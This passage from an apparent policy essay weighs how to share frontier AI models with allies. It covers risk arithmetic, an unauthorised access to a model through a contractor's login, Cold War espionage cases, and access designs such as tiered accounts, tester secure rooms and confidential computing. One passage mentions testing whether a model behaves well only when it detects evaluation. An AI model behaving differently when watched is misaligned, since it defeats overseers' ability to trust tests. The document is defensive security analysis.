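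Even perfect figures for these cases would be a poor guide to the risk of weight theft. The three whistleblowers exposed wrongdoing to the public, whereas an engineer who sells a model to a foreign intelligence service has other motives and tries to keep the sale secret. Grimes also left out attempts by outsiders to uncover the secret, but a state attacker would recruit people. His work supports the weaker conclusion that doubling the number of people who could leak roughly doubles the risk, as long as the risk is small.

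### An account is not a copy

So far the formula assumes that every partner holds a copy of the weights. For partners with query access, it needs a separate term for the risk of a misused account.

Suppose the holder keeps the only copy of the weights, at 5%, and gives accounts to three partners. Each partner has a 20% chance of letting an outsider misuse its account in a given year. The chance of at least one misuse is then 48.8%, but the chance that someone steals the weights stays near 5%. If the harm from losing the weights is 100 and the harm from a misused account is 2, the expected harm is

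5% × 100 + 3 × 20% × 2 = 6.2

If the three partners instead held copies, each with a 5% chance of being stolen, the expected harm would be 18.5. Giving them accounts results in less expected harm in this example, even though outsiders are much more likely to misuse an account than to steal a copy.

The result depends on the harm figure of 2. That may be about right if someone borrows an account for a few days, but it would be far too low if they used it to break into a power company or collected enough answers to train a competing model. An account can also help an attacker reach the holder's own systems, which would raise the 5%.

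### The Mythos vendor incident

Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 through a contractor, a kind of partner that a coalition could easily forget to count. They used the credentials of a forum member who worked for the contractor, which evaluated Anthropic's models, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic had offered a preview of Mythos to eight large companies (Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia) and about 40 other organisations. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre reportedly had access too, but the outsiders did not get in through any of these organisations.

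They still had to find the model. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that they guessed its online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Mercor data gave no access by itself, but it made the contractor's credentials more useful because it helped them work out where to try them. Multiplying the risks at separate companies would miss this combination.

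The group was still using the model when Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the intrusion on 21 April. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The users reportedly avoided cyberattacks and gave Mythos harmless tasks so that nobody would notice them. If so, monitoring only for dangerous requests would have detected little.

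There is no sign that the intruders copied the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. A California government bulletin, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), put their number at three and reported a week later that Anthropic had revoked their access and had no other concerns about access controls.

The incident therefore belongs in the risk model's term for misused accounts. It is weak evidence about how easily a state could steal a weight file, since the intruders never needed to get near one. David Lindner, the security executive who called a leak nearly inevitable, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China had already breached the AI model. The intrusion makes that more plausible, because a state could have recruited the same contractor, but it doesn't show that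 one did.

The incident also gives a rough check on the leak rates Grimes estimated. If 5,000 people had access, in line with Lindner's guess of thousands, the chance of a leak in the first month would be about 1 in 600 at the lowest rate and 1 in 10 at the highest. One incident can't establish a rate, but this one makes the lowest rate look far too optimistic for account access. People may be more willing to let friends try a new AI model than to reveal a state secret.

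About 200 organisations had access to Mythos after Anthropic's expansion in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of having an account misused, the yearly chance of at least one misuse would rise from 39% with 50 organisations to 87% with 200. A holder could reasonably accept that increase for accounts if it can detect misuse and close them quickly, and if the new organisations fix enough software flaws to make up for it, but it would be reckless to accept the same odds for copies of the weights.

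Fortune learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic itself had left details about it in a publicly accessible database, a leak that removing every partner would not have prevented.

### What if spies are already inside?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible government-led effort to build AI far more capable than humans, judged that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated all of America's frontier labs. If the holder's own risk of theft is already 80%, adding three partners at 5% each raises the total to only 83%, so refusing them would do little to protect the weights.

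However, spies who penetrate a company can't necessarily take everything. They may read its messages for years without getting near its weights. The distillation campaigns that US agencies alleged in September also make it harder to believe that Chinese developers have the weights, since they would hardly need to collect the models' answers if they did. The Chinese state might have stolen a model and kept it from those developers, but that would be a different and probably smaller loss.

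The argument that partners add little risk because the holder is insecure would also justify sharing copies freely now, even though the holder could not take them back when its own security improved.

A partner could also reduce the holder's own risk. Its intelligence service might intercept messages about a planned theft, or recognise a recruiter whom American investigators had never seen. By the formula, if the holder and one partner each have a 5% risk, the partner would have to reduce the holder's risk to zero to keep the total at 5%. If the holder's risk is 20% and the partner's is 5%, the partner need only reduce the holder's risk to 15.8% to keep the total at 20%. Help with counterintelligence can therefore justify giving a copy to a partner that is much more secure than the holder, but is unlikely to do so for a partner that is about equally secure.

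An ally can also pass on a warning without having a copy of the weights. A holder that shares nothing with its allies might lose some of their goodwill, but it could offer them accounts or test results instead of a copy.

### Would refused allies create new targets?

Refusing to share can also add sites, if the allies respond by building their own models. Suppose the holder's risk of theft stays at 5% and three allies start separate national projects with a 10% risk each. The chance of at least one theft is then 30.7%, compared with 18.5% for a coalition with four copies at 5% each, so sharing looks safer on these figures.

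The comparison is fair only if the allies would otherwise build their own models, sharing would persuade them not to, and a thief would want those models about as much as the holder's. It also depends on the national projects being less secure than partner sites under common rules. That seems plausible for a rushed new project, though a small project with one building and few staff might be easier to protect.

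If a national model is worse than one anybody can download, its weights add nothing to the risk. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public closed ones, so a new national project could easily fail to produce anything a state attacker would want. Even if its model was mediocre overall, the project might still have a valuable training method, or the model might have a dangerous narrow skill, such as designing pathogens.

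Suppose each refused ally has a chance b of building a model as valuable as the holder's. Each then contributes 10% × b to the risk. If b is one in ten, the total risk after refusal is 7.8%. If b is one half, both policies carry a risk of 18.5%. On these invented figures, giving allies copies is safer than refusing them only if each is more likely than not to build something equally worth stealing. Few allies are that likely to do so today, given what a frontier training run costs.

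The threat of rival projects is a better argument for giving allies accounts than for giving them copies of the weights. If an account is reliable enough that an ally doesn't need a national project, the coalition avoids adding a new site, and there is no second copy of the holder's weights. But if the ally builds its own model anyway, perhaps because it doesn't trust the holder to keep the account open, the coalition has both the national project and the risk that the account will be misused.

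America also has several frontier companies, so treating it as one holder with a 5% risk is already too simple. Three companies at 5% each have a combined risk of 14.3%. Merging them would lower the risk only if the single project's risk were below 14.3%. Forethought expects such a project to have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to do it. But the project could also be a more valuable target, attract serious attacks earlier, and employ so many people that its attack surface was larger.

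Forethought therefore finds it unclear whether a merger would make theft less likely. It thinks a merger would probably do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended site and would have even more reason to try. The same may be true of an international project. Replacing four national sites with one allied site could keep out many criminals, but it could also give the most capable intelligence services a single target worth nearly all their effort.

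## What happened when allies shared military secrets before?

Military alliances have shared secrets since the 1940s, and many of their leaks are now public. No AI coalition has run long enough to have a comparable record. In four well-documented cases (the atomic bomb, signals intelligence, NATO and the F-35 fighter), Americans leaked at least as much as their allies did. Sharing with allies still gave foreign spies more ways to get the secrets, and two of the most damaging spies got access because one government took another's word that they could be trusted.

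### Quebec and Los Alamos

Britain had the first atomic secret worth sharing. In July 1941 a British scientific committee code-named MAUD concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Britain shared the findings with American scientists that summer, and in October President Roosevelt approved a larger effort. The first big leak came that same month, before there was an atomic alliance, when the report reached Moscow through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with the report at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

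The United States and Britain joined their atomic bomb projects in August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred them from using the bomb against each other and required each to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling a third country about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work. Its members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information, while other scientists could exchange information with people working on the same part of the project. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants, which would matter most to industry after the war.

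The agreement included no procedure for vetting people. According to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the American army, which ran the project, accepted Britain's written assurances about its scientists without asking for the basis of those assurances, because Britain was a sovereign nation. One of the scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist. The British government had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a communist, but could not verify them.

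Fuchs worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the type of uranium a bomb needs. He was one of three Britons with complete access to that research. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and stayed until June 1946. He gave the Soviets detailed written figures from both places and kept spying after he went home. British authorities acting on an American lead arrested him in early 1950.

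The committee counted four people with direct access who had betrayed atomic secrets. Three came from the British side: Fuchs, Allan Nunn May, who handed uranium samples to a Soviet officer in Canada, and Bruno Pontecorvo, who disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled, but assumed that the Soviets now knew whatever he knew. The fourth, David Greenglass, was an American army machinist at Los Alamos.

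The same committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have taken materially longer without British and Canadian help. Its list of spies, which makes sharing with Britain look like a disaster, was also incomplete. AFSA (1950), the American codebreaking agency that preceded the NSA, reported in August 1950 that the FBI had identified and arrested every major figure in the atomic spy ring. But at least two Americans at Los Alamos had been missed. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb, was not publicly known as a spy until 1995, when the US government released decoded Soviet cables. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified another, an army technician named Oscar Seborer. Seborer was working for the US Navy when AFSA wrote its memo. He sailed to Europe in July 1951 and never came back.

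Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were American. In 2007, Russia revealed another American spy, George Koval, who had worked at other sites in the project. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies, so the one spy from the partner country may have done more harm there than the three Americans.

### How much time did the spies save?

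The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The joint committee thought spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with advancing it by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report. A summary of Holloway's later book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a wider range, of months or even years.

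Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, was more cautious. When a member of Parliament asked for a public account of the damage, he replied that "we cannot know" what the Soviets already knew (Hansard, 1951).

American forecasts don't establish how much stolen secrets sped up the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1946, scientists estimated that the Soviets would need until about 1951 to build one, and two years later the physicist Arthur Compton said he wouldn't be surprised if they took until 1970, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. The Soviets beat the 1951 estimate by about two years, but some of that gap may be because Americans underestimated Soviet scientists and engineers.

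A bomb needs both a design and enough plutonium, so the earliest possible test is at the later of two dates:

test date = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready)

Suppose the plutonium would have been ready in August 1949 in any case. The stolen design saved six months if Soviet physicists would have needed until February 1950 to produce their own, two years if they would have needed until August 1951, and nothing if they would have finished before the plutonium was ready.

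The joint committee instead asked how far ahead the American project would have been if it had started with what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945. But America had uranium from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet Union still did not know where it would get enough, even though scientists it had sent to Germany in May had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Holloway writes that Igor Kurchatov, the director of the Soviet project, thought this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The Soviets later had to shut down a reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had told them about the best American method of making it.

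Other evidence suggests that the design information saved a lot of time. Fuchs warned the Soviets, who had no plutonium to test, that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which makes plutonium unusable in the simplest kind of bomb. Los Alamos had discovered the problem in 1944 and, with far more resources, took about a year to make a different design work. The Soviets copied that design because, as their chief weapon designer told Holloway, they were under pressure to be quick. A saving of about a year is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't justify calling 18 months a minimum. In *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, Gibson (2025) credits three spies with enabling the Soviet success. That is probably too strong, since Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without them, only more slowly.

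The Soviet hydrogen bomb program came close to being an experiment on the value of stolen secrets. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design from 1946, and the Soviets set up two groups. One received the stolen design, and the other, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov's group developed its own design, which the Soviets tested successfully in August 1953. The stolen design did not lead to a working bomb. A stolen method can mislead the thief if its owner hasn't yet discovered that it doesn't work.

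### The ban and the British bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials had to ask London for a photocopy of the agreement because they had no authenticated text. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation".

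Truman and Attlee disagreed about what the promise of atomic cooperation covered. According to Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee asked for help building atomic plants, and Truman answered that the promise covered only basic science. American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium, which benefited them, but much less on work that would benefit Britain.

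The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended most of the exchange. Few members of Congress knew of the secret Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, later told Churchill that it would not have passed if Congress had seen the agreement.

The ban did limit one leak. Fuchs had returned to Britain by then, and most of what he knew about American weapons dated from before he left, so in 1948 he was still passing on a hydrogen bomb design from 1946. The joint committee noted in 1951 that it knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946, whereas Britain had suffered two more breaches. That comparison supports refusing to share secrets, though the committee didn't know about the spies Hall and Seborer.

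The ban did not stop Britain from getting the bomb. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build one, and Britain tested it off Australia in October 1952. They might have built it even if cooperation had continued, since Britain had announced plans for plutonium reactors before the act passed. But losing that cooperation made ministers more afraid of depending on America, and Britain spent years rediscovering things its scientists had helped to work out during the war.

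Britain also had uranium ore to bargain with. Under a 1946 arrangement, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and British stocks piled up while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain gave up much of this ore, along with its veto over American use of the bomb, in return for technical exchanges in nine areas. According to Arneson, the Americans applied the agreement more restrictively than the British wanted. Fuchs's arrest in 1950 then helped wreck talks on a fuller partnership.

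Cooperation resumed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the next month. A treaty signed in July 1958, still in force, let the two countries exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials. Congress had changed the law to allow such sharing only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons. This condition reduced the harm a leak could do, since the partner already knew much of the secret, but it also gave other allies a reason to develop their own weapons. A coalition that shared AI training methods only with countries that already had frontier models would create the same incentive.

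### Signals intelligence

The United States took the opposite approach with codebreaking. In March 1946, five months before the atomic ban, it signed what became known as the UKUSA Agreement with Britain. By default, each side would share almost everything it got from foreign communications, including raw intercepts, broken codes, translations and techniques, though either could ask for an exception. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade, and the group is now called the Five Eyes.

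Members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership divided the work roughly by geography. Australia intercepted communications from South and East Asia, for example, and New Zealand covered the South Pacific. They adopted common rules for clearing people and marking documents, and agreed not to tell outsiders about the partnership without consent. Each member also kept its own listening stations, so any member that left would lose future intelligence from all the others. In 1946, by contrast, American officials had less reason to keep sharing atomic secrets with Britain, because they thought they already had most of what it could give them.

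Kim Philby is the partnership's most famous traitor. As British intelligence's representative in Washington from 1949 to 1951, he learned that American codebreakers were reading wartime Soviet cables. He told Moscow that they were close to identifying Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had spied from inside the Washington embassy. Maclean fled in May 1951.

But William Weisband, an American linguist at the main US codebreaking centre, had told the Soviets about the codebreaking years before Philby arrived. In 1948, less than two years before the Korean War, the Soviet Union changed most of its important codes, and American and British codebreakers lost much of what they had been reading. NSA historians have since ranked this among the worst intelligence losses in American history. The government never charged Weisband with espionage, but he served a year in prison for ignoring a summons.

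Sharing secrets also exposes allies to American leaks, a risk seldom raised by people who ask whether partners are safe enough to receive American secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American contractor, exposed British and Australian secrets when he gave journalists a huge collection of NSA files. British officials later counted about 58,000 British intelligence documents among them. Newspapers also used the files to report that Australia had targeted the Indonesian president's phone, and Indonesia recalled its ambassador and suspended some security cooperation with Australia.

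Partners have leaked shared secrets too. In 2007, Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell intelligence. He sold shared intelligence to Russia for more than four years, earning a few thousand dollars a month. An American tip helped the Canadian police catch him.

The partnership survived all of this, and one early crisis improved it. In the late 1940s, decoded cables showed that Soviet spies were getting documents from Australia's foreign ministry. The United States stopped sending Australia classified information in 1948, then gradually resumed after Australia created a new security service in 1949. Unlike Britain under the atomic ban, Australia knew what it had to fix and had a good chance of regaining access.

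### NATO's many members

NATO shares secrets among 32 countries, up from 12 at its founding in 1949. It classifies them at four levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, with a separate marking for nuclear information from America and Britain. Staff log the most sensitive papers in a chain of registries. Cleared officials are supposed to see only what their jobs require, and nobody may downgrade a document without the consent of the country that wrote it.

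Each alliance member grants security clearances to its own citizens, and the others accept them. Members compensate by withholding some information. For example, they may give the alliance a finished assessment of Russian forces without explaining how they got the information. A spy at headquarters can then steal the conclusions but has a harder time identifying the sources.

Rainer Rupp, a West German economist who worked at NATO headquarters from 1977, photographed documents for East Germany, including some marked Cosmic Top Secret. They covered NATO's defence plans and what it knew about the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. In a war, the leaks could have done NATO serious harm. No war came, and Rupp's defenders argue that he made peace safer by telling a nervous Soviet leadership in 1983 that NATO was not preparing to attack. It isn't clear how much Soviet leaders relied on him. German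 authorities identified him only after East Germany collapsed and its intelligence records came to light. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 1994.

Herman Simm was a more awkward case because his job was to protect the secrets. Russian intelligence recruited Simm, a former Soviet police colonel, in 1995, when he worked for Estonia's defence ministry. In 2001 he became head of the Estonian office responsible for state secrets. After Estonia joined NATO in 2004, he helped decide which Estonians could see alliance documents. He passed many of these documents to Russia before his arrest in 2008. Estonia had more reason than most members to fear Russia and had not been careless about it. But rules about handling documents could not have undone Simm's recruitment, which happened nine years before Estonia joined NATO.

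Clyde Conrad, an American army sergeant stationed in West Germany, may have done as much harm as either of them. He sold NATO war plans to Hungary from the 1970s and recruited other soldiers to keep the supply going after he retired. A German court sentenced him to life in prison in 1990.

### The F-35

The F-35 is the closest of the four cases to modern software. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the stealth fighter, in tiers based largely on how much they paid. Britain contributed about a tenth of the planned development cost and was alone in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second tier, and Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark in the third. These contributions gave the partners influence over the requirements and a better chance of manufacturing work, but not the source code, the human-readable version of the aircraft's software.

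Britain pushed hard for enough access to operate and upgrade its jets independently, and in 2006 it threatened to pull out. The two governments then agreed that Britain would be able to operate and upgrade the jets itself, but in 2009 an American official confirmed that no country would get the code. Partners instead get files with data on enemy radars and targets for the aircraft to use. Specialists, some of them seconded from partner countries, prepare these files at an air base in Florida. Israel is the exception and can use its own systems.

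This arrangement keeps the most valuable knowledge in one country, but it leaves every partner's air force dependent on that country. In 2025 some European politicians asked whether Washington could disable their jets. The Pentagon denied that there was a kill switch, but a jet without updated files would gradually become more vulnerable to new defences.

Hackers seeking data about the F-35 targeted contractors. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft's design and electronics. They didn't get the most sensitive material, which was reportedly on computers with no internet connection. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had lived in Canada, pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-35. The same year, a hacker took 30 gigabytes of data about the F-35 and other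 weapons from an Australian engineering firm with about 50 employees, which had left default passwords on internet-facing systems. The data was commercially sensitive but not classified.

The Australian theft fits the argument for worrying about the weakest site, because a small supplier several contracts removed from the Pentagon held data worth stealing. But the larger losses seem to have come through American companies. American officials believe China used stolen data in its own stealth fighters. China still struggled for years to build good enough engines, which depend on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy from a drawing.

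Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme for a different reason. It had joined in 2002, made more than 900 parts and planned to buy about 100 jets. But it also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and American officials feared that operating the two together would let Russia learn how to detect the F-35. The United States announced Turkey's removal in July 2019, five days after the first Russian equipment arrived.

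The jets built for Turkey had not left the United States, so the Americans kept them. The Pentagon estimated that replacing Turkish suppliers would cost at least $500 million. Turkish pilots and engineers kept whatever they had learned. Expulsion protected the aircraft but did not persuade Turkey to give up the S-400. Expelling Turkey would have been much harder a year or two later, when dozens of the jets would have been in the country.

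### Who leaked more?

| Case | Leaks on the partners' side | Leaks on the American side |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fuchs, May, probably Pontecorvo | Greenglass, Hall, Seborer, Koval |
| Signals intelligence | Philby, Delisle | Weisband, Snowden |
| NATO | Rupp, Simm | Conrad |
| F-35 | Australian engineering firm | Several American contractors |

A longer list would include many more Americans, such as James Hall, an army analyst who sold eavesdropping secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. But America has far more people who could leak. In 2013 about 1.5 million people held American top secret clearances, while New Zealand's signals agency employed a few hundred.

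Per head, the British at Los Alamos were much riskier than the Americans, but one spy is too little evidence for a rule about allies. Britain sent about two dozen scientists, and one, Fuchs, was a spy. Three spies are known among the several thousand Americans there. If Fuchs had failed his British vetting, the mission would have had no known spies. The two groups also differed in what they knew, since nearly all the British were scientists with valuable knowledge and most of the Americans were not. The joint committee estimated that only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people in the whole wartime project could have given the Soviets sweeping and vital information.

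Small groups did not clearly protect secrets better than large ones. The atomic partnership had only three countries, yet it lost its central secret within two years of the Quebec Agreement. NATO had many more members and lost many documents, but nothing as valuable as a bomb design, mainly because its members never gave it anything comparable. The number of people with deep access seems to have mattered more than the number of countries. Still, each new country brought risks from its own history, as Estonia did with Simm.

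Refusing to share secrets worked best when the refusal was narrow. Withholding the F-35's source code kept it away from partners' suppliers, and no theft of the full code is publicly known. The United States suspended sharing with Australia over a problem that Australia could fix. The ban on sharing atomic secrets was much broader. It added years of work for Britain, a close ally, and both Britain and the Soviet Union still built the bomb.

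### The spies nobody caught

These comparisons include only the spies we know about, and they were discovered largely by luck. Routine security checks caught almost none of the people in the table. Codebreakers exposed Fuchs, and a Soviet embassy clerk who defected exposed May. Rupp might have retired quietly if East Germany had survived. The FBI learned about Seborer in 1955 from an informant inside the American Communist Party, but his story stayed in its files until Klehr and Haynes found it.

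The bias affects the comparison between allies and Americans. In 1951 the known atomic spies were mostly from the British side, but by 2019 they were about evenly divided between the British side and the Americans. The final count is unknown because Russian archives are mostly closed and China's intelligence archives have never opened. Thefts by China are probably the most undercounted, since none of its archives are available.

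A secret can also look well kept when it isn't. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, yet Germany didn't find out during the war about its success against German ciphers, and the public learned almost nothing about it until the 1970s. The Soviet Union did know during the war, because Cairncross worked there for a time and passed on decoded German messages. An AI company's weights could likewise have been stolen even if they had never appeared online.

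### Where a model differs from a bomb

A stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium for someone who steals a model's weights, but running the model takes relatively few of them, so the second date in the test-date formula hardly matters. Stolen weights could therefore let a rival catch up in a day, whereas the bomb design saved the Soviets perhaps a year or two.

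Stealing model weights also takes less skill than atomic spying did. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought a major atomic spy had to be a trained specialist with critical access and a willingness to betray the project. Greenglass more or less had the access and the willingness, but when a Soviet official asked him for a formula about the bomb's explosives, he couldn't provide it. A technician can copy a weight file without understanding it, so if security is bad, a junior administrator may be as great a risk as the chief scientist. The committee's figure of a few hundred dangerous people out of 200,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many people could betray an AI project.

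Stolen weights are also easier to trust than stolen bomb secrets, because someone who has them can run the model and see whether it works. Beria doubted his own spies' reports, and a second source such as Hall was useful partly because he could confirm what Fuchs had said.

Codebreakers also have more reason to suspect a leak than a company whose model weights have been stolen. The Soviets changed their codes after learning that Americans were reading them, and the Americans lost the source. A company still has its model after a theft, so it may not notice. The F-35 arrangement is a limited guide too, because a jet without new files becomes less useful as enemy defences change, while a stolen model keeps the abilities it had when it was copied.

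The atomic comparison works better for algorithmic insights. Fuchs carried methods in his head and on paper and told the Soviets which approaches had succeeded, but they still had to do the expensive work of building the bomb. An AI researcher who moved between allied laboratories could do the same. The main ideas behind the bomb stayed useful for years, so protecting them was worth a lot of inconvenience, but many training methods will become outdated sooner.

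## How can partners use a model without being able to copy it?

Partners can use a model without having a copy, much as air forces fly the F-35 without its source code. The safest way is to keep the weights at the holder's site and let partners send in questions. A holder can also run the model on machines in a partner's country, which gives the partner more control over its data. But the holder then depends on the chips' security features to protect the weights, and researchers have broken those features on machines they had physical access to.

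### Accounts with different limits

A holder can offer one set of weights as several products by changing the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same underlying model is sold to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2 and offered only to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2. Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. A partner that passes the checks for Mythos can use more of the model's abilities without the holder sending it any new files.

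For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This design suits a few hundred organisations that staff can check one by one, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands to need such tools eventually, so it has also expanded a verification programme that security teams can apply to.

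OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above the standard service. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red does so on more powerful models for authorised attack tests. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval even for Red customers. Governments can also apply. After approval, an administrator must choose which staff or projects may use the extra abilities, and customers may not resell them or build them into products for outsiders.

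Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also pass a government ID check, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved internet addresses. These checks make a stolen password much less useful. With them in place, the group that reached Mythos through a contractor's login might also have needed the contractor's device or network.

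According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. A spy who controls a computer inside an approved ministry would pass them all, because the requests would come from the right device and address. The spy could not take the weights this way, but could use the model or save its answers for distillation.

Logs help the holder notice such a spy, but they can also contain details of unfixed flaws in a partner's systems. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default. It plans to offer a system that stores questions and answers on the customer's own computers and runs automated monitoring there. An allied defence ministry would probably prefer that system, though the holder's investigators might have to ask the ministry for its records after an alarm.

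The holder can end query access at any moment, and its government can order it to do so. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. It does give notice of some changes, such as the removal of an older cybersecurity model from its developer service on 1 February 2027. Such notice lets partners plan ahead, which they could not do for the June shutdown.

### What testers need

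Testers need more access than customers do because they are trying to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards by further training, so testing only the guarded version would understate the danger. Testers may want to do some of this training themselves, to see how easily it removes refusals or brings out a hidden skill. They may also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Readings of its internal calculations could reveal this even if its answers do not.

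The holder can allow all of these tests without handing over the weights. It can invite testers to a secure room at its own site, where they work without their phones at a terminal on the isolated network. Staff check any notes or files before the testers take them home. Alternatively, the testers can stay in their own country and send their test programs over a remote session. The holder's machines run the programs next to the weights and return only the results. The secure room makes it harder to photograph a screen or share a login. The remote session is more convenient, and a partner could run the same tests on each new version without travelling.

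Readings from inside a model need special care because they can reveal the weights. Suppose a simplified layer multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results. A tester who sees that inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, can work out that the weights are 2 and 3. A real layer may have thousands of inputs, but someone with enough readings of its inputs and outputs can use the same algebra.

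Recovering a layer this way takes roughly as much data as copying it, so the cap on outgoing data still slows a thief down, as long as the holder counts testers' readings towards it. The cap also slows honest testers. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the readings for one token take up 2 megabytes, which would need 20 seconds to send out at 100 kilobytes a second. Testers would do better to analyse the readings inside the building and take out only their conclusions.

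Nobody has settled how much access is enough. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. Some security researchers have complained that they don't understand what kind of access they have. So when testers report finding nothing dangerous, a government should ask what they were able to try.

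The holder can end any of this access at once or withhold its next model, as Anthropic did from Britain's institute in September.

### Running encrypted weights in a partner's country

A holder that wants to run weights abroad can use confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide a program and its data from the computer's owner. It works roughly like this:

1. The holder encrypts the weight file and sends it to the partner's data centre. Without the key, the file is useless.
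2. A machine there starts up in a protected mode. Its chips take a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The holder checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software it has approved. This remote proof is called attestation.
4. If everything matches, the holder sends the decryption key to the protected part of the machine.
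5. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts answering questions.

If the partner's engineers change the software, for instance to add a command that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the holder withholds the key. The protection has to cover the AI processors too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's system encrypts the links between the main processor and the AI processors, and among the AI processors themselves. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a complete design must keep questions encrypted on the way in and answers encrypted until they reach the user.

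Encryption slows the model down only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7% for a small model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

The same features can also hide the partner's questions from the holder. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service of this kind, with published rules for which model and software versions may run. This could help government testers protect their own secrets. For example, a test of whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid might describe real weaknesses in the grid, which the testers would not want the holder's staff to read.

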